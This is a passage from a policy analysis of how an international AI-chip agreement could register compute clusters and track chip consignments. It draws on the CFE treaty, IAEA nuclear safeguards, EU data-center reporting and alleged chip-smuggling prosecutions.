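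Thresholds also go out of date. Expressing them in H100-equivalents or TPP accounts for faster chips, but not for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years 37 chips could do what takes 1,000 today, and the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 0.6. Many personal computers might then be above it. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

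The obvious answer is to revise thresholds regularly, but whether they should rise or fall depends on their purpose. MIRI wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, so its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. The Bureau wanted to keep foreign clusters about a year behind the largest ones, so its allowances rose. An approved company's allowance per country was 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and would have reached 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027. Unless negotiators agree on one of these aims, they will disagree at every review.

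The two documents also handle revision differently. The Bureau published its figures up to 2027 in advance, which let companies plan, and promised to review later ones annually. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

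Lowering a threshold also creates a practical problem, because the newly covered owners have never had to report anything. If sellers had to keep records of smaller sales from the start, the authorities would at least know whom to ask. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by asking governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

### Uses other than training

The training-time formula doesn't cover chips that run finished models, and running models can be dangerous too. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it processes, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each one. Chips usually run models much less efficiently than they train them, so suppose each performs only 10^14 useful operations per second. The 758 H100s at the US licensing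 line could then produce about 380,000 tokens per second, enough for 38,000 copies of the model to write ten tokens per second each.

The same cluster would need four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. A government worried mainly about new models could ignore the cluster, but not one worried about automated hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for its rule. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training but acknowledge that once someone has built a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement would also have to control its use. To cover use, the parties could calculate a second significant quantity from the number of copies of such a model they are prepared to overlook, and use the smaller of the two quantities.

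The parties could also exempt harmless uses. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Such an exemption relieves the owners of some large fleets, but they can later switch those chips to other work. A chip register would not show the switch, because the chips would not have moved. Parties that rely on notifications would do better to count these chips and exempt their owners only from later obligations.

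### Operations, memory, power or money

Operations per second is the best basic measure because it goes directly into the formula. Officials can calculate it from the manufacturer's specifications without opening a server. The parties must agree in advance on the number format, which the 2023 order apparently did not specify. TPP largely solves this problem because it already accounts for bit length. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP.

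Memory works well as a second test because it catches some chips that a test based on operations would miss. Nvidia's H20 is far slower than an H100 but has slightly more memory, at 96 gigabytes against 80. It would take about 107 H20s to exceed the speed of 16 H100s, but only 14 to exceed their combined memory. This difference matters most for running models, because a model has to fit in memory and the chips must constantly read from it. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed overall, but they included it in their definition to make it harder to train a model across many small, undeclared clusters.

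One advantage of measuring power is that outsiders can estimate it from substations, cooling equipment and utility records. The South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, cites the International Energy Agency's definition of a hyperscale data center as one that consumes at least 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American households. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, 100 megawatts would run about 70,000 chips.

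Power use would be a useful measure for the loose agreement, since 100,000 chips would need around 140 megawatts. For a strict agreement, the figure would be 1.4 megawatts, which many factories and office buildings use. Power use also doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, and newer chips do more work per watt, so a limit in megawatts would allow more computing with each generation. The briefing mentions another definition, which adds a minimum of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor space, but an ordinary web company could meet it without owning any accelerators.

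Spending is the easiest quantity to find in existing records because companies already keep invoices and pay tax. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the strict significant quantity is worth about $31 million and the loose one about $3.1 billion. But prices change too quickly for a legal threshold, and a company that rents its chips may never buy any. Purchase records are more useful for checking declarations. If a company's accounts show $50 million spent on accelerators and it has declared no cluster, an auditor has reason to investigate.

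## Registering clusters instead of chips

An owner whose chips exceed the reporting threshold could declare a whole site as one entry, listing its capacity and chip types, and send a notification only when the entry changes. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, worked in much the same way. It limited battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and it covered far more items than the nuclear treaties did. By late 1994, with a year of reductions left, its members had cut about 35,000 weapons.

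### The CFE's 10 percent rule

The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required every member to provide a full list each 15 December, showing its forces as of 1 January. The list named each regiment, brigade or air wing, and any battalion or squadron based elsewhere. For each unit, it gave the peacetime location with coordinates and the number of weapons of each type. Storage sites and repair units had their own entries. The protocol did not require serial numbers, so the list did not distinguish between two tanks of the same type.

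Between the annual lists, a member had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in the structure of its forces. It also had to report any change of 10 percent or more in a unit's holdings in one of the five categories, measured from the last annual list. This report was due within five days of the change and stated the unit's new holdings.

A regiment with 90 tanks that gave up eight had nothing to report until December. If it gave up four in March and five in June, the total reached 10 percent in June, and the regiment then had five days to report the change. If it exchanged eight old tanks for eight modern ones, it still had 90, so the rule did not require a message, although the next annual list would show the new type.

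Members also reported how many weapons of each type had entered or left service during the year, and how many had entered or left the treaty's area, which ended at the Urals. Other members could then check whether last year's list, plus additions and minus removals, matched this year's. If an army removed its weapons from a declared site but kept using the site, the annual reports continued to list its location for three years.

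Under these rules, small movements could go unreported for up to a year. That was acceptable in a treaty meant to prevent a large surprise attack, where a difference of eight tanks hardly matters.

### A register entry for 100,000 chips

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI includes a similar register for AI chips. Governments would list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the size below which training a banned model would take about two years. Each entry would give the location, the type and quantity of chips, the network links between them, and serial numbers "where available". An entry for an invented site might look like this:

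| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Site 14, with coordinates and a plan of its two halls |
| Date of count | 1 January |
| Chips | 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers |
| Capacity | 100,000 H100-equivalents (1,582 million TPP) |
| Links | One network joining both halls |
| Broken and spare chips | 1,500, included in the total |
| Peak power | 140 megawatts |
| Serial numbers | Attached file with 100,000 lines |

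The draft does not call for the power figure, but other parties could compare it with electricity records. The file of serial numbers is as long as any chip-by-chip list, but the owner sends fewer messages because it does not have to report each chip's movement.

Suppose the example country keeps 9 million of its chips at 90 sites of this size and the other million in 2,000 clusters averaging 500 chips. If it updated every entry every 90 days, it would file about 8,400 updates a year, compared with 22 million notices under a chip-by-chip system.

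A 10 percent rule copied from the CFE would require an extra message from Site 14 only when its holdings had changed by 10,000 chips since the last full list. Many movements would stay below that:

| Movement since the last full list | Message required? |
|---|---|
| 9,000 chips leave for good | No |
| 6,000 chips leave in March and 6,000 more in May | Yes, in May |
| Each month, 9,000 chips leave and 9,000 of the same model replace them | No |
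| 9,000 B300s replace 9,000 H100s | Only if the rule counts capacity, which rises by 13.5 percent |
| 5,000 chips go out for repair during the year, a few at a time, and return | No |
| A new customer rents the whole site | No |

The 9,000 chips in the first row are nine times the significant quantity for a strict agreement (1,000 chips), but less than a tenth of the quantity for a loose one (100,000). The next full list would show the loss if the chips were still missing, but 9,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 31 hours and be back in their racks before the count. If all 90 large sites did the same at once, 810,000 chips would be missing and no site would have sent a message.

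The monthly exchange is harder to detect, because the next list would still show 100,000 H100s. Over a year, 108,000 chips would leave the site, and their replacements might even be broken. Only the serial numbers would reveal this, which is a good reason to include them in a register that otherwise counts chips by site.

A percentage limit also works badly for small sites. A change of five chips would require a message at a cluster of 50, while a change of 9,999 at Site 14 would not. A fixed limit, such as 500 chips, would work better. If 5 percent of Site 14's chips went out for repair each year and came back after two weeks, about 190 would be away at any time, too few to trigger a message. If repairs took two months, about 820 would be away, which would exceed the limit. The 90 large sites could still lose about 45,000 chips in total without reporting it, so a strict agreement would also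 need a limit on the combined change across all sites.

The parties would also have to define a site. The CFE allowed a member to treat sub-units within 15 kilometers of each other, or of their headquarters, as one location. The European Union's rules on data-center energy reporting, by contrast, require a separate report for each data center, even when several share a campus. If the owner of Site 14 had to declare its two halls separately, with 50,000 chips in each, moving 6,000 chips from one hall to the other would change both entries by 12 percent, but it would not change a campus-wide entry. The campus is probably the better unit for detecting diversion, since chips moved between its halls are still under the same guard.

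### Duties that still follow each chip

MIRI's draft would require governments to update the register at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", at home or abroad. Neither requirement depends on a percentage. The agreement's technical body would have to approve the transfer first, and inspectors could watch it. In a safety or security emergency, the parties could move the chips and report as soon as practicable.

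The draft sets no minimum size for a transfer. One notice could presumably cover a whole truckload, but a single accelerator going out for repair would also need notice and approval. On the assumption above, Site 14 sends out about 14 chips a day, so a two-week wait would hold up some 190 broken chips, which an operator could tolerate. The approvals would be a greater burden, because the example country sends half a million chips for repair each year. The technical body would probably have to give standing permission for routine repairs and ask for a summary afterwards.

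Disposal works chip by chip too. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell parts without permission. This would stop owners from writing off good chips as scrap and using them elsewhere, but it would also create a backlog. The example country retires a million chips a year, so if certification took six months, about 500,000 retired chips would be in storage at any time. Inspectors would have to be able to find them all, because thieves could get a strict significant quantity by taking 0.2 percent of them.

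The draft would have new chips monitored before they reach any cluster, from the fabrication of memory and processors through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until they are installed at a declared site. Plants where such tracking was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between members would normally be approved, but sales to outsiders normally would not.

The register therefore replaces chip-by-chip messages only for chips in a declared cluster. Production tracking and disposal still need a record for each chip, as does the register where serial numbers are available.

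### Why register existing chips at all

Scher and colleagues reject a cheaper agreement that would track only new production, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The world's computing capacity is growing so quickly that the chips already in service will soon be a small share. But one percent of the example country's present fleet is 100,000 chips, which would be just as useful to a violator after the fleet had doubled.

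Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough either, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also can't check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is. Remote checks built into the chips might change that, but the researchers expect these to take another two to five years to develop, and owners could decline to install the necessary updates on old chips.

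Besides listing clusters, their draft would gather them into fewer facilities, so that governments could monitor them more easily and disable them in a crisis. Large data centers could stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into a monitored building, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, because companies that rent cloud computing already work that way. But a hospital or weapons laboratory that bought its own chips to keep its data on the premises might find it onerous.

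They admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, forgo some benefits of AI and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Governments that consider this less likely could still adopt the register and the 90-day updates without the relocation and the approvals, which would make the system less secure but much cheaper.

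Secrecy may be a harder objection to answer than cost. A list of every large cluster, with coordinates and network links, would be valuable to competitors and, in a war, to anyone choosing targets. The parties to START I had the same worry and put their coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, although Scher and colleagues concede that other members might find this unfair.

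Companies have resisted much milder reporting requirements. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, responded to the EU's energy-reporting plans by recommending that the authorities erase the data companies had submitted. *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, calls confidentiality and commercial sensitivity the scheme's most notable difficulty. Governments could keep a chip register confidential, but they could not erase old entries, because they would need them to check new ones.

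### The first inventory

The first list would be the hardest to get right. If a cluster were left off, no notification would ever be required for it, and every later update could still add up. The CFE's members had trouble with this step even though they were counting their own armies. *Désarmement classique et sécurité en Europe*, a French-language book on the treaty, lists three early disputes with the Soviet Union, over weapons it had moved east of the Urals, the number of its units subject to verification, and equipment missing from its first data for certain units. The treaty allowed 90 days after signature for corrections. It survived these disputes and broke down after Russia stopped taking part in 2007. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the dispute was about Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova and NATO's enlargement.

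MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. An appendix sets out a slower timetable, which starts with the largest sites:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the 120-day limit and is probably the more realistic of the two. Authorities would begin with mandatory declarations and compare them with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could then interview data-center technicians, inspect suspicious buildings and pay owners to bring in their chips. The largest sites come first because they hold most of the chips and could reach the training limits soonest. Day 1 is feasible only if governments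 locate those sites before the agreement takes effect, as the appendix recommends.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Other parties would want to check the first list without relying on the government that wrote it. Scher and colleagues estimate that these parties could probably find sites with 10,000 chips or more, might or might not find sites with 1,000, and would struggle to find sites with fewer than 100.

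Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what a satellite would see. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, yet it fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Such a small building with so much cooling equipment stands out, since only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

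Power use likewise becomes less revealing as clusters shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. A site with 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single study of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

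These limits assume that the owner isn't hiding the cluster. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s, so a government might run a large cluster without connecting it to the grid. It could also put the chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminum smelters. Underwater sites are a more exotic possibility, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats their feasibility at the scale of frontier training as an open question.

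Chips may be easier to hide at a declared site, where people expect to see cooling equipment and power lines. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They would also use records from suppliers of other specialized data-center equipment.

Sales records can show how many chips are missing even when they do not show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. The share is low partly because Epoch AI chose to catalog only large, visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would reduce the untraced 4.5 million to around a million, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound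 would fail if a known owner hid some of its own chips. Even if it holds, a million chips would be ten times the loose significant quantity.

### How many owners would report

The EU has already tried to make data centers report to a common database. Since 2024, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to submit their energy use, water use and other figures every year. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35 percent, reported in the first round.

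| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Six countries supplied no usable reports. The percentages are approximate because the estimated totals come partly from a directory that operators join voluntarily. According to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, no country could give full information on how many data centers it had.

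Some of the reports received were doubtful. The average site declared about 17 megawatts of installed computing power, which would use 150 gigawatt-hours a year at full load, but average reported consumption was 20 gigawatt-hours. Median capacity and median consumption are much more consistent, so a few operators probably entered figures in the wrong units. A chip register would need automatic checks for such errors, because one misplaced decimal point could create or erase a significant quantity on paper.

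The second round was not much better. Worries about confidentiality compromised it, according to *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) by the Uptime Institute, a data-center research firm. Gore-Langton's *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (2026) reports that the official list in the Netherlands had 104 data centers, while the industry's own association counted 186.

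Electricity suppliers gave a fuller picture. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, reports in *Datacenters verbruiken 5,0 procent van de elektriciteit* (2026) that data centers received 5,664 gigawatt-hours in 2025. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* that about 50 of the roughly 200 sites received 93 percent of this electricity. The other 150 averaged about 0.3 megawatts each, far below what satellites can reliably detect. A cooperative government can thus find quite small data centers through their electricity supply, at least when the owners have no reason to hide them.

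Electricity records still cannot show what is inside a data center. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer used 1.17 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026). That is an average of 134 megawatts, about enough to run 100,000 H100s, but an inspector would have to go inside to see whether the complex holds any.

A chip agreement would presumably have stricter enforcement and more political attention than the EU's reporting duty, so its response rate should be higher. But most of the operators that didn't report to the EU were probably not hiding anything. Many advertise for customers, and some may not have known about the duty or may have objected to sharing the data. Owners of small chip clusters could also fail to report without trying to hide anything.

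In the example country, assume that all 90 large sites register and that the 2,000 small clusters respond at various rates:

| Share of small clusters that register | Chips missing from the first list |
|---|---|
| 35% (EU average) | 650,000 |
| 73% (Germany) | 270,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

A loose agreement could probably work with only 90 percent of clusters registered. The chips in the unregistered clusters would add up to one significant quantity, but a violator would have to collect them from 200 clusters. Under a strict agreement, two unregistered clusters of average size would be enough to make up a significant quantity.

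## Notifying consignments instead of single chips

A cluster register gives the number of chips at a site, but it doesn't show where new ones came from or where missing ones went. To trace them, the parties need reports on deliveries between sites. Nuclear inspectors have used such reports since the 1970s, with the batch as the unit. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a batch as a portion of material whose composition and quantity are described by a single set of specifications or measurements. A batch may be one fuel assembly, several similar ones, or a drum of powder.

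### Batches in nuclear safeguards

Some nuclear material stays in whole pieces, such as fuel assemblies in storage. Inspectors can count these and read their identification numbers, and the count should match the records exactly. Powders and liquids are harder to account for, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects the material balance to be uncertain by about 1 percent.

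Accelerators can be counted individually once the packaging plant has tested them. Earlier in production they are a little more like nuclear material in powder form, because nobody knows exactly how many working chips a wafer will yield. Technicians open servers and swap parts far more often than anyone takes apart a nuclear fuel assembly, so a chip agreement should treat the chip as the item and the rack or consignment as the batch.

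Nuclear operators divide their sites into accounting areas, and an inventory change report records what enters or leaves each area. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018) describes the older of two formats for these reports, which copies the 80-column cards of the early 1970s. Each line gives the date, the sending and receiving areas, the type of change, the batch name, the number of items, and the material's form and weight. A line can record up to 9,999 items, so one line could cover 1,440 chips.

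Each area numbers its reports consecutively. If report 25 arrives after report 23, the agency knows that report 24 is missing. A correction must repeat the whole line and cite the entry it replaces, which keeps the old figure on record.

The state must send the report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change took place. It must report a delivery on 17 June by 30 July, for example, and the agency may learn of some movements two months after they happen. That would be too slow for a strict chip agreement, because a consignment of 1,440 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft, in about eight days.

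International transfers of nuclear material also need advance notice if they exceed one "effective kilogram". For plutonium this is an ordinary kilogram. For enriched uranium it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent equal one effective kilogram. Smaller shipments to the same state within three months count together.

The exporting state normally gives this notice at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The state describes the material and says where and when the shipper will pack it, when it should leave and arrive, and at what point the receiving state becomes responsible for it. The importing state gives its own notice, with the planned unpacking date. Inspectors can then check the material at either end and seal the containers, but they must not delay the shipment. MIRI's draft has the same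 two-week period for chips, but the transfer must wait for approval.

One kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Applying the same fraction to chips would set the threshold for advance notice at 125 chips under a strict agreement and 12,500 under a loose one. A consignment of 1,440 chips would need advance notice only under the strict agreement.

The IAEA already handles more messages than chip consignments would produce. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency receives about 900,000 transaction reports a year, including 500,000 for transfers. At the example country's rate, the whole world would send perhaps 70,000 consignment notices. Matching senders' reports with receivers' reports takes more work than receiving them, since the IAEA's software automatically matches about 95 percent of domestic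 transfers but only 25 percent of foreign ones.

### A notice for 1,440 chips

Suppose that a server factory abroad sells 1,440 H100s to Site 14, the data center with 100,000 chips described earlier. A notice modelled on the nuclear ones might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Notice number | Factory 7, number 412 |
| Sender | Factory 7, with its registered address |
| Receiver | Site 14, with its registered address |
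| Chip model | Nvidia H100 |
| Quantity | 1,440 chips in 180 servers, packed as 20 racks |
| Total capacity | 1,440 H100-equivalents (22.8 million TPP) |
| Dates | Packing 3 March, dispatch 5 March, expected arrival 8 March |
| Route | By air through one named transit airport, then by road |
| Change of responsibility | When Site 14 signs for each rack |
| Crate seals | 20 seal numbers, added at packing |
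| Serial numbers | 20 sealed lists, one per rack, added at packing |
| Corrects notice | None |

The total capacity can be calculated from the model and quantity, so including it is a useful check for typing errors. The route matters most for consignments that pass through a third country, because the agency then knows where to ask if they don't arrive.

The sealed lists commit the factory to 1,440 serial numbers without revealing them. For each rack, the factory puts the 72 serial numbers in a file and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically work back from the fingerprint to the file. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a likely list and test it against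 the fingerprint, because serial numbers often run in sequence.

The factory sends the agency the 20 fingerprints and keeps the files. If an inspector later wants to check the ninth rack, the factory hands over that rack's file and the inspector recalculates its fingerprint. If the result matches the fingerprint in the notice, the file contains the numbers that the factory recorded before shipping. The 1,368 numbers in the other files stay secret.

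Site 14 also receives the random numbers. It scans the chips as it unpacks them and calculates its own fingerprints, which should match the factory's. This would catch a packing mistake without the agency seeing any serial numbers, but not two companies that had agreed on a false list, since a fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the list since the notice. A company might also claim to have lost a file, so the agreement should either treat an unavailable file as 72 missing chips or require a third party to keep a spare copy.

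### From the factory to Site 14

The factory files the notice on 17 February, two weeks before packing. The notice describes a planned shipment and doesn't change anyone's account. The racks leave on 5 March, and the factory reports the dispatch.

The first aircraft has room for only 12 racks, and the other eight follow a week later. Site 14 files two receipts, both under notice number 412. If it gave the second delivery a new number, the agency's records would show 576 chips as missing in transit and another 576 as received but never shipped. Cain and colleagues point out that one nuclear shipment may also have several receipts, so the software has to allow for this.

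During installation, technicians at Site 14 find 12 faulty chips and send them back. Site 14 is now the sender, and its return notice cites number 412 and has its own sealed list. The accounts for this consignment run as follows:

| Date | Event | In transit | At Site 14 | Back at factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 20 racks leave the factory | 1,440 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 March | 12 racks arrive | 576 | 864 | 0 |
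| 15 March | 8 racks arrive | 0 | 1,440 | 0 |
| 22 March | 12 faulty chips leave | 12 | 1,428 | 0 |
| 29 March | The factory receives them | 0 | 1,428 | 12 |

Every row adds up to 1,440. Replacements for the faulty chips would need a new notice, because they have different serial numbers and the factory still has to account for the old chips.

Gilligan and colleagues advise nuclear sites to report a receipt under the sender's batch name and with the sender's figures, and to submit corrections afterwards. If Site 14 had counted only 863 chips in the first delivery, it should likewise have reported the sender's figure of 864 and then entered a difference of one, so that the disagreement stayed visible in the records.

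Even a return of 12 chips can be large enough to follow. The IAEA leaves unmatched transfers below about 0.002 significant quantities out of its regular statements to governments. This limit would be two chips in a strict agreement and 200 in a loose one, so 12 chips would exceed only the strict limit. If each of the roughly 2,800 consignments of new chips for the example country led to 12 returned chips, about 33,000 chips a year would go back to factories, or 33 times the strict significant quantity. The total could be higher if the factory replaces only whole eight-chip boards, because 12 faults on 12 different boards would then mean returning 96 chips, most of them working.

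### Before or after, singly or in totals

Inspectors can verify the most when they are notified before a movement. They can watch the factory pack the racks, count the chips, seal the crates and check the seals at Site 14. If they are notified only after arrival, they can confirm that the right chips are at Site 14 now, but they may not be able to tell whether the chips were running somewhere else the week before.

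Advance notice doesn't have to slow down trade. A sales contract normally comes well before the racks are ready, so the two-week notice period can run while the factory is building them. If the factory had to hold finished racks for two weeks, about $45 million worth of chips would stand idle for 1 percent of a four-year working life, costing roughly $430,000 per consignment. Notice could also help thieves by revealing when a valuable cargo will be on the road, so the exact route and dates should go only to the agency.

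Gilligan and colleagues describe an exercise in which a state reports an export, then learns that the ship broke down and returned without making the delivery. If this happened to a consignment of chips, the factory should record the return under the original number and keep the dispatch in the records. Inspectors would then know how long the chips had been away from the factory.

Monthly totals might not require less reporting than a notice for each consignment. The example country's 2,090 registered clusters would file about 25,000 reports a year if each reported every month. Totals would let an inspector compare a site's stock with its receipts and dispatches, but they would not show which delivery had lost chips. If 1,440 chips left a site on the 3rd and came back on the 28th, they would have had time for three training runs of 10^24 operations, but a net total would show no change. Separate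 totals for arrivals and departures would show 1,440 each way, but not where the chips had been.

Monthly totals are better suited to repairs. The nuclear rules allow operators to combine small amounts, such as laboratory samples, into one reported change. A monthly repair list would let an inspector judge whether a site was sending away more chips than a site of its size would need to repair, and the attached serial numbers would show whether the same chips came back.

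How much an inspector could learn from a consignment notice also depends on the serial numbers:

| Question | Numbers disclosed | Numbers sealed | No numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the count on site match the notice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did this chip come from that consignment? | Yes | Yes, once the sender opens the rack's list | No |
| Have two sites reported the same chip? | Yes, by automatic search | Only if the lists of both are open | No |

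Disclosure is the simplest option and the best way to catch double reporting. But a full file of serial numbers and dates would reveal to competitors who bought which chips and how many failed. It could also help a foreign intelligence service identify the hardware in a particular laboratory. Some governments would probably refuse to share it with other parties.

Sealed lists are a reasonable compromise if inspectors open enough of them at random. To catch a company that reported the same 1,440 chips at two sites, inspectors would have to open lists from both. Sealing could also let the parties start sooner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building a secure-chips agreement in phases, starting with unique IDs and a chip registry, then adding a chain of custody and random audits. With sealed lists, companies could begin keeping a chain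 of custody before governments had agreed on who may read the registry.

### Splitting and repacking

Under the strict agreement, a sender could try to avoid advance notice by dividing the 1,440 chips into 12 parcels of 120, each just below the threshold of 125. The dispatch reports would then show 12 suspiciously similar entries. A three-month rule like the nuclear one would add the parcels together, so the second would bring the total to 240 and require advance notice.

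The nuclear rule adds up shipments by receiving state, so a sender could not avoid it by using several shell companies in one country. The sender could still avoid it by sending each parcel to a different country. The parties could close this gap by also adding up everything a sender exports in three months.

Honest companies also repack chips. For example, a distributor might receive three consignments totalling 4,320 chips and divide them among 30 customers. Nuclear operators record this kind of change as "rebatching", with a minus entry for each old batch and a plus entry for each new one, and the two totals must be equal. Under the same rule, if the distributor's new consignments came to only 4,300 chips, the accounts would show that 20 had gone missing at that warehouse.

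Swapping one chip for another during repacking would not change the totals. An inspector could detect the swap from the sealed lists, but only if the distributor files new fingerprints whenever it moves chips between racks. The inspector would then open the old and new lists and trace a chip between them.

Repairs also gradually make the original lists obsolete. If technicians replace 5 percent of the chips in a year, only about 2.5 percent (0.95^72) of 72-chip racks will still have all their original chips. Data centers would therefore have to renew their fingerprints regularly, perhaps with each 90-day update of the cluster register.

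### Weaker chips and dummy servers

A dishonest receiver could sell the 72 H100s from one rack and replace them with 72 much slower H20s. The books would still show 1,440 chips and 1,440 H100-equivalents, although the true capacity would have fallen to about 1,380. If the H20s kept their own serial numbers, an inspector who checked the rack against its list would find 72 mismatches. If the receiver had also moved the H100s' labels onto the H20s, the serial numbers would match the list, and only a test of the chips themselves would reveal the swap.

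US prosecutors allege a cruder deception in a case against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use, and many of them went on to China. The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to show the manufacturer's auditors. Before a US government inspection, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers to the replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent.

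Consignment notices alone might not have exposed such a scheme. The manufacturer would have reported each dispatch and the buyer each receipt. An inspector comparing the stickers with an opened list would have found that they matched.

The best clues would have come from the servers' power use and repairs after delivery. At $31,000 to $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion buys roughly 50,000 to 80,000 chips, which would need about 70 to 110 megawatts. If 5 percent go out for repair each year, 50,000 working chips should produce some 2,500 repair entries annually. Dummies use no power and never fail. The buyer could claim that the servers were in storage, but it would then have to explain why it kept buying more.

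The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious as the purchases grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly responded by arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space. A receiver's registered capacity should therefore come from its electricity supplier or an inspection, not from documents the receiver provides.

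### Transit through a third country

The servers in that case allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, and then to China in unmarked boxes. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another alleged plan, to send chips from a California company to China through Thailand. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* finds seemingly legitimate companies, Southeast Asian transit points and relabeled goods in the records of five prosecutions.

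A chip agreement would need receipts within days, and probably a short message from the transit country when the crates arrive and leave. Nuclear safeguards are a weak model for this. A state does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because the material crosses its territory, so a transit country has no receipt to report. If the receiving country is outside the safeguards system, the exporter must arrange for that country to confirm the transfer within three months of taking responsibility for the material.

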